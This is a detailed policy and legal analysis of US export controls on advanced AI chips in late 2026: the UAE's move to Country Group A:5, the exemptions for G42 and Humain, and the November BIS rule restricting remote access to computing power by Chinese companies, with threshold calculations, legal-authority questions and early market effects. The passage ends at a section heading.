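On 10 July 2026 BIS removed the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 and added it to A:5 (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). Unlike Norway, the UAE still faces a licence requirement, and BIS exempted only the recipients on a list.

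| Recipient of the chips | Destination-based licence since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Not needed |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42, in the UAE | Not needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries, in the UAE | Not needed |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund | Needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
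| Other companies in the UAE, including state-owned ones | Needed, unless BIS adds them to the list |
| Humain, or any of the eight US companies, in Saudi Arabia | Needed |
| Nscale in Norway | Not needed |

To join the list, a company can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, the decision depends on US security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's compliance record.

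The exemption for G42 and Core42 lasts 270 days from the date the rule took effect, and the published text gives the deadline as 6 April. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) gives it as 10 April, which is 270 days after the rule's publication. BIS said the two companies will have to apply for approval if they have not become "U.S. companies" by the deadline, but it did not define the term. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that it could mean moving their headquarters, coming under an American parent or changing their shareholders. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the exemption rather than restructure the companies.

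Even restructuring might not be enough. Under a note in the regulation, the exemption expires automatically unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and the note makes no exception for companies that have become American.

The July rule also weakened licence conditions, the tool that set the Gulf apart from Europe. If G42 can receive chips without a licence, BIS has no licence to attach conditions to. G42's list entry does not restrict whom it may serve. Section 750.7 of the EAR also generally frees buyers from the conditions of older licences once they can receive the same goods without one, so some of the November 2025 terms may have lapsed. The US government may still hold G42 to private commitments, and G42 knows that BIS can let the exemption expire.

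BIS requires that "the ultimate consignee and all end users" be on the list. This probably doesn't ban renting to anyone else, because the EAR define an end user as someone who both receives and uses the item, and under BIS's 2009 reasoning a remote customer receives nothing. Such a ban would also stop G42 from renting a few chips to an Emirati hospital, which BIS can hardly have intended.

Going by the public rules alone, G42 could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company between July and November 2026 about as freely as Nscale could. G42 would have faced the same legal doubts if it had bought a cluster for a single Chinese tenant.

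BIS kept one important safeguard, which is that companies on the list must still comply with the end-use and end-user controls in part 744 of the EAR. In November BIS added its worldwide control on data centres to that part. G42 now needs a licence to provide restricted companies with computing power above that rule's threshold, which is less than 1% of what the Commerce Department approved for G42 in 2025. Microsoft and the other American companies on the list face the same limit.

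### Did the November 2026 rule add a licence for the UAE?

Law firms describe this part of the November rule differently. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a "new license requirement" for chips going to the UAE, with an exception for deals involving only preapproved recipients. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and A&O Shearman list five newly covered countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS's own summary of the rule lists the same five and does not mention the UAE.

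The July rule suggests an explanation. At the time, BIS still controlled the most powerful chips (category 3A090.a) under a worldwide licence requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule. It enforced that requirement only for certain countries and companies, and said in July that it would keep enforcing it for the UAE. In November it abolished the worldwide requirement and returned to one based on country groups. The UAE was by then in group A:5, so chips going there would have needed no destination-based licence unless BIS named the country separately.

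The provision that Holland & Knight describes therefore probably rewords a requirement that already applied. In July, BIS had already named the UAE in the parallel requirement for less powerful chips (category 3A090.b). The change should make little practical difference to G42 or to a company that needed a licence before.

The exemptions differ between the UAE and the five new countries. In Malaysia, for example, any company with a US headquarters or ultimate parent can receive chips without a destination-based licence if the supplier meets reporting requirements. In the UAE, an American company has to be on the list. Anthropic is not on it, so a supplier could send chips to an Anthropic data centre in Malaysia without this kind of licence but would need one for the UAE.

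### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Even after the July rule, suppliers need a licence for advanced AI chips going to Saudi Arabia or Qatar. Humain, which belongs to the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, has no exemption like G42's. Park points out that the US government can revoke a Saudi licence for a specific product or user.

Humain's plans give BIS a lot of leverage. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain said it intended to buy 600,000 chips on the day it received approval for up to 35,000. In October 2026 it announced a project with Nvidia for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, starting late that year, with larger deployments from mid-2027. Elon Musk has also announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain. If Humain needs further licences for these projects, BIS can examine how it has used its earlier chips before approving more.

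Park attributes the UAE's better treatment partly to defence ties. The United States made the UAE a Major Defense Partner in 2024, a status that only India shares, while Saudi Arabia and Qatar are Major Non-NATO Allies. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities, and it is unclear whether a similar arrangement exists for Humain. But Saudi Arabia's less favourable treatment gives the US government more control over remote users, because a Saudi licence can still specify who they may be.

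### What the public can find out about customers

Humain has publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment, but this promise, like G42's, doesn't establish whether a Chinese company may rent Nvidia chips in its data centres. The terms against diversion don't clearly prohibit such rentals either, since "diversion" usually refers to goods that end up with someone other than the approved recipient. BIS may well have banned Chinese remote customers in the licences themselves, because risks involving China were a major subject of the negotiations and the issue very likely came up. Outsiders cannot check, however. After July, BIS could keep such a ban in force for G42 only through some other agreement.

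It is also hard to tell how closely anyone checks the customers. The BIS officer in the UAE covers sensitive American goods of all kinds in one of the world's main trading hubs, and looking for missing servers doesn't show who has logged in to them. G42's compliance system might record customers' identities and activities, but G42 operates it. At sites that Microsoft or Oracle runs, the American company can check its own customers.

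None of the documented Chinese leases with a published chip count is in the Gulf. This is only weak evidence that Chinese companies have not rented chips there, because a company owned by a sovereign wealth fund has less reason to disclose its contracts than Nscale had.

Chinese companies had good reasons to look elsewhere first. The Gulf had much less capacity, and until November 2026 a data centre in Malaysia could buy chips without the licence that one in Abu Dhabi needed. The UAE campus may become more attractive as it grows. Its developers intend it to serve customers across the wider region, so they will need to know who those customers are.

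### Chinese clouds in the Gulf

Chinese companies also run their own cloud services in the region. Huawei Cloud has operated in Saudi Arabia since September 2023, EnterpriseAM reports, and Alibaba Cloud has data centres in Dubai and Riyadh. Humain's promise not to buy from Huawei does not prevent Saudi customers from using Huawei's cloud.

US law limits which chips these services can use, because the 2023 licence requirement for restricted companies also covers their data centres in the Gulf. Alibaba could have bought Nvidia chips for Dubai before then, when the controls were narrower. Huawei has faced tighter American restrictions since 2019 and designs its own Ascend AI processors. The conditions that BIS puts on Nvidia chips for Humain or G42 do not let it control who uses Huawei's chips.

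A Chinese cloud company could also rent Nvidia chips from a neighbour in the Gulf and resell the computing time. Since November 2026, the neighbour has needed a licence to rent to it above the threshold, whoever the final customers are, because the cloud company itself is restricted.

### Are Gulf data centres easier to supervise than European ones?

American-run data centres in the Gulf are easier for US officials to investigate than foreign-run ones. If officials suspect that Microsoft is serving a prohibited customer in Abu Dhabi, they can question its managers and demand its records in the United States. They had no such access to Nscale in Norway. Even G42 has American operations to lose. Its subsidiary Core42 is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis.

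The UAE government also wants to keep its new A:5 status. In the November rule, BIS threatened to downgrade countries that tolerate evasion, which would hurt the UAE only four months after it joined the group. The UAE was one of nine US partners that pledged in November to safeguard sensitive AI technology. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf is deliberately making itself part of America's worldwide computing network.

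American-owned providers can still serve Chinese customers, though. Oracle is on the UAE list, and it also rented computing capacity to ByteDance and Tencent in Southeast Asia. Oracle cancelled the Tencent lease after US officials intervened, which shows that officials can influence an American provider quickly, but also that Oracle was willing to serve Tencent until then.

The supervision argument would also apply to fewer sites if American companies built less in the Gulf. President Trump threatened in November to tax US companies that build data centres abroad. The National reports that this could speed up home-grown AI development in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which would leave more of the computing power with local operators.

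Some security officials in the Trump administration worried about the Gulf states' ties to Beijing and warned that powerful computers or AI systems in the Gulf could benefit China's military, according to NDTV Profit. G42 has sold its Huawei interests, but Park notes that the Abu Dhabi funds ADIA and Mubadala still invest in China. These investments give Emirati officials a reason to avoid a dispute with Beijing over who may rent American chips, though they are not evidence that anyone has given Chinese companies access to the chips.

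Public oversight is a more serious weakness. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser and a member of the royal family, so an Emirati official investigating the company would have to confront one of the most powerful people in the country. The US side may also have a conflict of interest. An Abu Dhabi company, Aryam Investment 1, paid $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. Democratic lawmakers, who take control of Congress in January, have questioned whether the deal influenced the chip approvals and said before the midterm elections that they would investigate if they won.

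The operator therefore matters more than the region. A Microsoft data centre in Abu Dhabi is probably easier for the US government to supervise than Nscale's in Glomfjord. A G42 data centre may not be, because G42 can now receive chips without a licence and any remaining conditions on their use are secret. Humain is in between, because it still needs licences but their terms are also secret.

Placing computing power in the Gulf also carries a physical risk, regardless of who rents it. Strikes in March 2026 hit two of Amazon's facilities in the UAE. In September, Amazon said it could not restore access to data that customers had stored only in one of its zones there.

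## The US rule of November 2026 on foreign data centres

Since 19 November 2026, operators outside the United States, such as G42 in Abu Dhabi and Nscale in Norway, have needed a US licence to start renting large amounts of computing power on US-controlled chips to a Chinese company. They have 90 days to get a licence for services they already provided. In the same rule, BIS restricted chip shipments to five countries, tightened its controls on chip factories and reinterpreted a requirement from 2023.

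BIS issued this as an "interim final rule", which takes effect at once but which BIS can revise after receiving public comments. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027. US export law exempts BIS from the usual duty to consult the public first, as Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes of another rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to enforce the rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the administration was split over whether to issue the rule. Nvidia's troubles also contributed to the timing. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties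 to a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company under criminal investigation, and returned to the post later that month. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, believes the controversy drove the rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

### When a shipment needs a licence

The main provision is section 744.24 of the EAR, an end-use control on advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer these items if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that gives or will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The usual licence exceptions do not apply. BIS will decide applications case by case, but Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS has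 not explained which factors it will consider.

The supplier has to apply for a licence at the time of sale, whether it is Nvidia, a server maker such as Dell, or a reseller. BIS can also notify a company individually that a particular shipment needs a licence.

The requirement depends on the data centre, not on who the chips are for, so one large Chinese customer can complicate every later purchase for the same site. Suppose a Norwegian operator rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, then orders another 200 for the same data centre to serve a local bank. Under the wording that law firms quote, the supplier needs a licence for the bank's chips too, because the data centre is above the threshold.

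The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. Chips installed in Virginia have not been exported, and an in-country transfer can happen only in a foreign country, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. A Chinese company that loses its cluster in Johor could in principle rent one in Virginia without a licence under this section. US officials can supervise a provider in Virginia much more easily, but the company could train the same models there, and BIS says it wants to stop restricted companies from training advanced models on American chips.

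### The threshold in chips

One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A customer with 757 H100s is just below it, and one with 758 is above.

For the B200, Nvidia lists a server with eight chips at 72 petaflops for 8-bit work, or 9,000 trillion operations a second per chip. As with the H100, that figure assumes sparsity and has to be halved:

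TPP of one B200 = (9,000 ÷ 2) × 8 = 36,000

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333.3

The threshold is therefore 334 B200s. National Law Review reaches the same numbers and gives estimates for other hardware.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
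| Nvidia GB200 rack, 72 chips | 2.6 to 2.9 million | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack, 72 chips | 3.9 to 4.3 million | 3 or 4 |

The ranges for the racks reflect two ways of calculating. National Law Review multiplied the value of a single chip by 72, but Nvidia rates the chips in its racks somewhat higher than those it sells in eight-chip servers. Nvidia lists the GB300 rack at 1,080 petaflops of dense 4-bit work, which gives a TPP of 4.32 million. Three racks therefore total 12.96 million and exceed the threshold, whereas on National Law Review's figures they fall just under it. An operator near the threshold would have to confirm with BIS which figure applies.

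ByteDance's 2,304 B200s at Glomfjord are well above it:

2,304 × 36,000 = 82,944,000, or 6.9 times the threshold

The other large leases that journalists have documented exceed the threshold by more. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan are at 45 times the threshold, and its roughly 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia would be at about 30 times. The 36,000 Blackwells planned for ByteDance in Malaysia would be at 108 times if all are B200s.

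BIS set the limit lower than in its earlier AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. But the earlier limit covered chips that a customer received, while the new one covers computing power that restricted companies can use.

Smaller leases can still be useful. DeepSeek disclosed that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. The same number of chip-hours on 757 H100s would take about five months. The most advanced models of 2026 need far more computing power, but a customer below the threshold could still adapt an existing model or run one for a moderate number of users. The threshold also doesn't depend on the length of the lease, so a restricted company that rents 1,000 H100s for a week is above it, while one that rents 700 for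 five years is not.

### Linked data centres

BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which are separate sites, connected physically or digitally, that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot stay under the threshold by dividing a lease between such sites. If restricted companies use 500 H100s at each of two linked sites, the total is 1,000 and the requirement applies.

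It is less clear how closely the sites have to work together. Nearly all cloud companies connect their data centres, if only for billing, backups and customer logins. Those links alone probably do not make a "unified whole", but sites in Oslo and Frankfurt may well count as one if a customer can move jobs freely between them. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of adding up capacity two of the main issues for public comments.

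BIS appears to count the chips used by all restricted companies at a site together, so two Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would exceed the threshold. It does not appear to add up the chips one customer rents from unrelated operators. No single operator would know that total, and a regulator could find it only by collecting information from all of them. This gap matters more for running finished models, which a company can do on many small clusters, than for training the largest models, which need their chips close together.

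### Access "to or for" a restricted company

The threshold covers computing power supplied "to or for" restricted companies. The word "for" is meant to cover supply through intermediaries. A Singaporean cloud company that rents chips from an operator in Malaysia and resells the time to a laboratory in Beijing is giving the laboratory access to the chips, even though the laboratory has no contract with the operator.

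BIS goes further in the preamble, the explanatory text that accompanies the rule. According to Holland & Knight, it also covers an unrestricted customer that does any of the following:

- trains models for a restricted company
- participates in training models for one
- provides models to one.

The third case could apply to a lot of ordinary business. A French AI company that trains a model on 2,000 rented chips in Norway might sell access to that model to a retailer in Shanghai. It would then be providing a model to a restricted company, even though the retailer had no part in the training and may use very little computing power. It is also unclear whether publishing a model for anyone to download counts. BIS probably had contract training in mind, and a narrower definition would avoid covering every developer with a Chinese client.

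This is in some tension with another part of the rule, in which BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and so removed that rule's control on exports of the most advanced models' weights. A developer may therefore need a licence for its chips because it supplies a model to a Chinese company, even though BIS has dropped its general control on exporting the weights.

### What suppliers have to find out

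A supplier can easily check its own customer, but the rule also requires it to learn about that customer's customers. Under a note to section 744.24, suppliers have to obtain information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers. Those checks have to establish whether any customer is directly or indirectly owned or controlled by someone in Macau or a D:5 country.

If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS treats this as a red flag. BIS then presumes that the supplier knows the shipment needs a licence, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. The data centre may therefore be unable to buy new chips until it can explain who uses its old ones. This is a considerable change from 2009, when BIS told a provider that it need not ask about customers' nationality.

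Suppliers that ship chips without a licence also generally have to tell the recipient that it will need one if it later provides restricted companies with computing power above the threshold. The recipient, or whoever makes the transfer, is then responsible for applying, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

The presumption works best on operators that keep buying chips. A data centre that already has all the chips it needs has no supplier asking questions, although the licence requirement still applies to it. The presumption also works better against operators that don't answer than against those that lie. If an operator sends convincing records that name a Singaporean owner, a server maker in Texas has few ways to discover that the real owner is in Shenzhen.

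Ownership can be hard to assess even when customers disclose it truthfully. The licence requirement covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country, but the checks cover ownership and control more broadly. For example, a start-up in Singapore might have no parent company but a founder who lives in Beijing and holds 60% of the shares. The checks must cover the founder's stake, but it is less certain whether the start-up needs a licence. Jones Day describes the rule as covering companies that people in restricted countries own or control, while most other law firms mention only headquarters and parents. Holland & Knight thinks the note may extend the meaning of "ultimate parent" to include control. BIS wants to prevent companies from restructuring or spinning off businesses to avoid the rule, so it will probably prefer the wider reading. It would do better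 to state that reading in the requirement itself.

BIS has suspended a related rule, the Affiliates Rule, until 10 January 2027. It would extend Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones. During the suspension, putting Megaspeed on the Entity List does not automatically cover every subsidiary it may have.

Ryan Fedasiuk, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects the burden on data centres to be modest, since companies should already have some idea of whom they serve. In an interview in Hindustan Times, *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, he says compliance could be as simple as collecting basic customer information. That is plausible for a neocloud with ten large tenants, but harder to believe for a provider with thousands of customers, some of whom resell what they rent.

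### A new tenant on chips already abroad

The rule also applies to hardware that left the United States, or a factory in Taiwan, long before November 2026, because BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as an in-country transfer. If a Norwegian university stops renting 1,000 H100s and the operator rents them to a Chinese company instead, the operator needs a licence, even though the servers have not moved.

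Anyone who holds or is responsible for the chips can have this duty, including a company that bought them second-hand. Owners also cannot rely on the "de minimis" rule, which normally exempts foreign-made products with little US content. A server made in France with Nvidia chips is still covered.

The customer's purpose hardly matters under this rule, unlike under the policy statement of May 2025. The operator of a large enough cluster would need a licence even if a restricted company were using it to train a shopping assistant.

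The change-of-use approach is hard to apply to existing tenants. An operator that has rented the same chips to the same Chinese company since 2025 has not changed anything, so a transfer is hard to identify. BIS wrote a separate provision for these cases.

### Ninety days for existing services

Data centres that provided "significant" computing power to restricted companies before 19 November must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue doing so, or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale observes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the licence would exempt them from. BIS also does not define "significant" in this provision, though lawyers expect it to mean the same 12 million TPP.

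If an operator ignores the deadline, BIS may refuse to license its next shipment of chips or restrict the operator in some other way. Nscale could hardly take that risk, since it needs Nvidia chips to fulfil nearly all its contracts. An operator that plans to buy no more chips, and whose only large customer is Chinese, has much less to lose.

An operator must also have the licence by the deadline, not just have applied for it. BIS has not explained what happens if it is still considering an application on 17 February. One cloud executive said "no one knows how to apply for this licence", according to a Financial Times story that CNA ran as *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. If BIS is slow, operators may have to choose between cutting off a lawful customer and risking their chip supply, so it would be sensible to let them keep serving the customer while an application is pending.

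A separate transition provision lets companies complete shipments under the earlier rules if the goods were already on their way on 19 November and arrive within 30 days. The thirtieth day is a Saturday, so the research firm SemiAnalysis gives the deadline as Monday 21 December.

### Recommendation systems

ByteDance and Alibaba use AI chips to choose which videos or products to show people, and BIS did not want to restrict that. Section 744.24 does not require a licence if restricted companies use the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system". The supplier, or whoever makes the transfer, has to file a report with BIS to use the exception.

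The definition requires the system to be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. A&O Shearman notes that it excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. If ByteDance used a cluster to recommend videos during the day and train a video generator at night, the cluster would not qualify for the exception.

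It is hard to check what the chips are doing, because the same H100 can run either kind of job and BIS will at first have only a company's report to go on. The line between the two kinds of system is also not always clear, because a recommendation system may use a language model to work out what a video is about. According to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), systems that incorporate generative models do not qualify for the exception. On that reading, companies could lose it for ordinary systems, even if users never see generated content.

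### Five countries where most shipments need a licence

Section 742.6 now requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of these countries. The requirement depends on the destination, so it applies regardless of what the supplier knows about remote customers. BIS can therefore examine a project in Johor before the chips arrive, without having to show that anyone knew of a Chinese tenant.

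BIS chose these countries because it sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips will go to unauthorised buyers. Fedasiuk says the four in Southeast Asia are known hubs for smuggling or large-scale rental. The reason for including Brazil is less obvious, but Fedasiuk mentions its growing data-centre industry and weaker rules on disclosing who runs a business. BIS reviews applications case by case, considering how effective the country's export controls are and how well its authorities cooperate. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

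No licence is needed under this section when the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the supplier reports to BIS every month. According to National Law Review, each report must list the companies involved, their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the type and number of chips, their TPP and the date.

The exception does not cover section 744.24. Oracle can receive chips at its Johor site without a country licence, but the supplier still needs a data-centre licence if Oracle serves ByteDance there above the threshold. The monthly reports show where the chips went and who received them, but may not show who logs in.

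Suppliers outside these countries may see more demand as a result. Japan and Norway are not on the list, and both have hosted large Chinese customers. The worldwide control covers data centres there, but it depends on what suppliers and operators know. Fedasiuk thinks the US government may want to look at other markets later.

### What BIS now says about leases since 2023

Section 744.23 has required a licence since November 2023 for chips exported "for" a restricted company. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS asserts that this requirement was never limited to chips the company itself would receive. According to Holland & Knight, BIS holds that it also applied when a restricted company was a data centre's only remote user or used more than half of its computing power. BIS advises companies that violated the requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily.

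The section has no minimum size. On BIS's reading, it applies to a site with 100 H100s if a Chinese company uses 60 of them, even though 60 H100s are less than a tenth of the new threshold. This closes part of the gap for small leases, at least where the supplier knows that the site has one dominant Chinese customer.

The effect on past business could be larger. Many operators in Southeast Asia built data centres for a single Chinese tenant, believing the rental was lawful. National Law Review calls BIS's position retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about earlier deployments contestable.

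BIS can argue from the text, since the requirement has contained the word "for" from the beginning. But BIS asked the public whether to regulate cloud rentals when it added the requirement in October 2023, and its guidance of May 2026 did not mention remote customers. BIS would therefore have difficulty penalising an operator for a lease signed in 2025, because US courts generally expect the government to give fair notice of what it prohibits. It would have less difficulty penalising someone who bought a whole cluster for one Chinese company, which was always the riskiest arrangement.

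The 50% test resembles Nvidia's earlier cap on its cloud partners' Chinese business. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* describes that cap, citing CNBC reporting. Nvidia may have known how BIS read section 744.23, though the matching figure could be a coincidence. The tests differ slightly because Nvidia looked at a customer's whole business, while BIS looks at a data centre.

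### Chip factories, and chips outside US law

A Chinese company that can neither buy nor rent Nvidia chips could design its own and have a factory in another country make them. BIS already presumed that certain advanced chips were restricted AI chips unless the manufacturer could show otherwise. The new rule removes two of the ways to rebut this presumption when the designer or its ultimate parent is in one of the higher-risk country groups or the five newly listed countries. Such a designer now generally has to be "approved" or "authorized" under BIS's rules.

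Factories, and the companies that package and test chips, also need a licence to ship a chip in category 3A090.a to any country if the chip's designer is neither authorised nor approved. This affects designers outside China too. Holland & Knight warns of immediate disruption for Israeli designers, which cannot become authorised and so need BIS's approval.

These provisions support the control on rentals by making it harder for a data centre to replace its Nvidia chips with Chinese designs made abroad. But like the rest of the rule, they depend on factories using American technology, so BIS kept the worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule.

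The rule would not cover a chip with no link to US technology, even in a data centre in Malaysia with only Chinese customers. There are now too few such chips to replace those that Chinese companies rent. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy Albright Stonebridge, told NPR that Chinese chipmakers cannot meet demand and that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia, though supply could start to improve in 2027. Pak (2026), in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, also quotes Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, who thinks the restrictions are "great news" for Chinese chipmakers because they now have the domestic market to themselves. If these companies grow enough to export, BIS will also lose some control over foreign data centres.

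### Does BIS have the authority?

In 2009 BIS concluded that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Fedasiuk says that the Commerce Department had considered regulating such services in the mid-2000s, until its lawyers concluded that it lacked the power. BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly grant that power but has not become law. Opponents of the rule can argue that BIS has claimed a power that Congress had not yet granted.

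How strong that objection is depends on the part of the rule.

BIS's legal authority is strong when someone sells a chip. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it control exports and reexports of items, and it has long restricted them according to their intended use. Refusing to let Nvidia ship chips to a data centre that will serve ByteDance falls within this authority because it restricts the export of goods. The 2009 opinion does not prevent this, since BIS accepted there that it could limit remote use through conditions on the hardware.

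Renting existing chips to a new customer is harder to fit into the statute. The 2018 act defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, and does not mention movement. BIS can reasonably argue that a cluster has a new end use once it trains models for a Chinese company instead of a Norwegian university. An operator could reply that the end use is still renting out computing power, and that the customer never receives the chips. The statute is ambiguous, and since 2024 US courts have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of such statutes, so BIS would have to persuade a judge that its reading is better.

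The 90-day provision is the weakest part of the rule, because it may require a licence for a service that has not changed. WilmerHale's doubts about the statutory authority are strongest here. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (Legal 500, 2026) concludes that BIS has materially narrowed its earlier position but not completely overturned it. Ordinary cloud services and rentals of less powerful processors remain outside the regulations.

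The unpassed bill weakens BIS's case less than it might seem, because courts are cautious about inferring the meaning of an old statute from a later bill that never became law, and Congress sometimes confirms powers that an agency already has. But BIS's support for the bill is awkward, as it suggests that the agency also saw a gap in its powers.

A company that wanted to sue would face other obstacles. The 2018 act exempts BIS from most of the procedural law that people usually use to challenge federal rules. The company could still claim that BIS exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution, but judges tend to be reluctant to overrule the government on national security. It could also raise the issue as a defence if BIS tried to penalise it. Foreign operators have a reason to avoid court, because they need BIS's permission to buy more chips. No lawsuit against the rule had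 become public by 5 December 2026.

### Who will enforce it

BIS relies heavily on private companies. Suppliers have to question data centres, data centres have to screen their customers, and both risk their business if they get it wrong. This saves BIS a lot of work, but the agency still has to process licence applications, review monthly reports and recommender filings, and investigate cases where the paperwork looks doubtful. Fedasiuk calls the rule a major step but thinks it is "all going to come down to enforcement".

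The Megaspeed case shows how slow an investigation can be. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. US agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed the former executive, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal inquiry. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List only in late November 2026, about two years after opening its investigation.

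In that case the investigators looked for physical chips, which they could count. A breach of section 744.24 leaves the servers in place, so investigators would need contracts, login records and ownership information from several countries, and the authorities in some of them may see no reason to help. A large training run lasts only weeks or months, so a customer could finish it long before BIS reached a decision.

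BIS probably has its best chance of early detection when the chips are sold. Only a few companies make advanced AI servers, and they know which data centres are ordering thousands of chips. In the five listed countries, BIS also sees most orders before they ship. It will be harder for BIS to notice when an existing cluster gets a new tenant.

### The first weeks

Suppliers went further than the rule required. On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro passed this on to their customers. Nvidia declined to comment, and the newspaper's sources did not know whether the halt was temporary. The rule requires a licence for shipments to these countries rather than banning them, and it exempts American-owned recipients if suppliers report them.

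Chip sellers have also warned neoclouds that they will get no Nvidia chips if they rent any capacity to Chinese companies, according to CNBC. This condition is much stricter than the 12 million TPP threshold. A seller that refuses all such neoclouds does not have to work out whether Chinese companies are using 700 or 800 H100s at a site. If the practice lasts, small leases to Chinese companies could disappear even though they remain legal.

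Companies have discussed sales of thousands of Nvidia B300 chips since the rule came out, and two sources told CNBC that the chips appeared to have been meant for data centres with Chinese customers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers seek buyers after US tightens China remote-access rules*. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* reports that the hourly price of renting a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 in late October to $7.19 about a month later, according to an index by the company Liquid Compute. Some of the fall may have had other causes, since investors were also losing confidence in AI companies at the time. Operators in Asia are trying to find American customers for the spare capacity.

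Banks also stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for Aolani's project in Malaysia, and ByteDance may abandon its lease there. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), published on 5 December. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train more in China and to use foreign data centres mainly for running finished models. That shift would make sense if they can still find many small leases abroad, though BIS says the rule is meant to cover both training and running advanced models.

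The effects on Chinese models will take longer to appear. An unnamed source forecast that Moonshot could take more than a year between major releases if it lost all its overseas computing power. Moonshot's existing providers do not need licences until February. Li told NPR that higher costs will slow innovation at Chinese AI companies.

The Chinese government objected on 17 November. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and violating understandings between the two countries. He warned that China would take "necessary measures" to protect its interests but did not say what they would be. Fedasiuk thinks retaliation would be awkward for Beijing because the government has always denied that China's AI companies depend on foreign chips.

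By 5 December, two and a half weeks after the rule took effect, no company had publicly reported receiving a licence under section 744.24. The first decisions will show whether BIS, reviewing applications "case by case", will let ordinary commercial leases to ByteDance or Tencent continue or refuse nearly all of them.

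## Common rules among allied countries

Host governments have direct powers over data centres that BIS lacks, but few have used them to control rentals. By early December 2026, two weeks after the US rule took effect, no country with large rentals to Chinese customers had publicly introduced its own licence requirement for them. The United States can try to persuade these governments to pass matching laws, offer them chips with conditions attached, or threaten them with penalties.

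### Matching laws: the precedent of chipmaking machines

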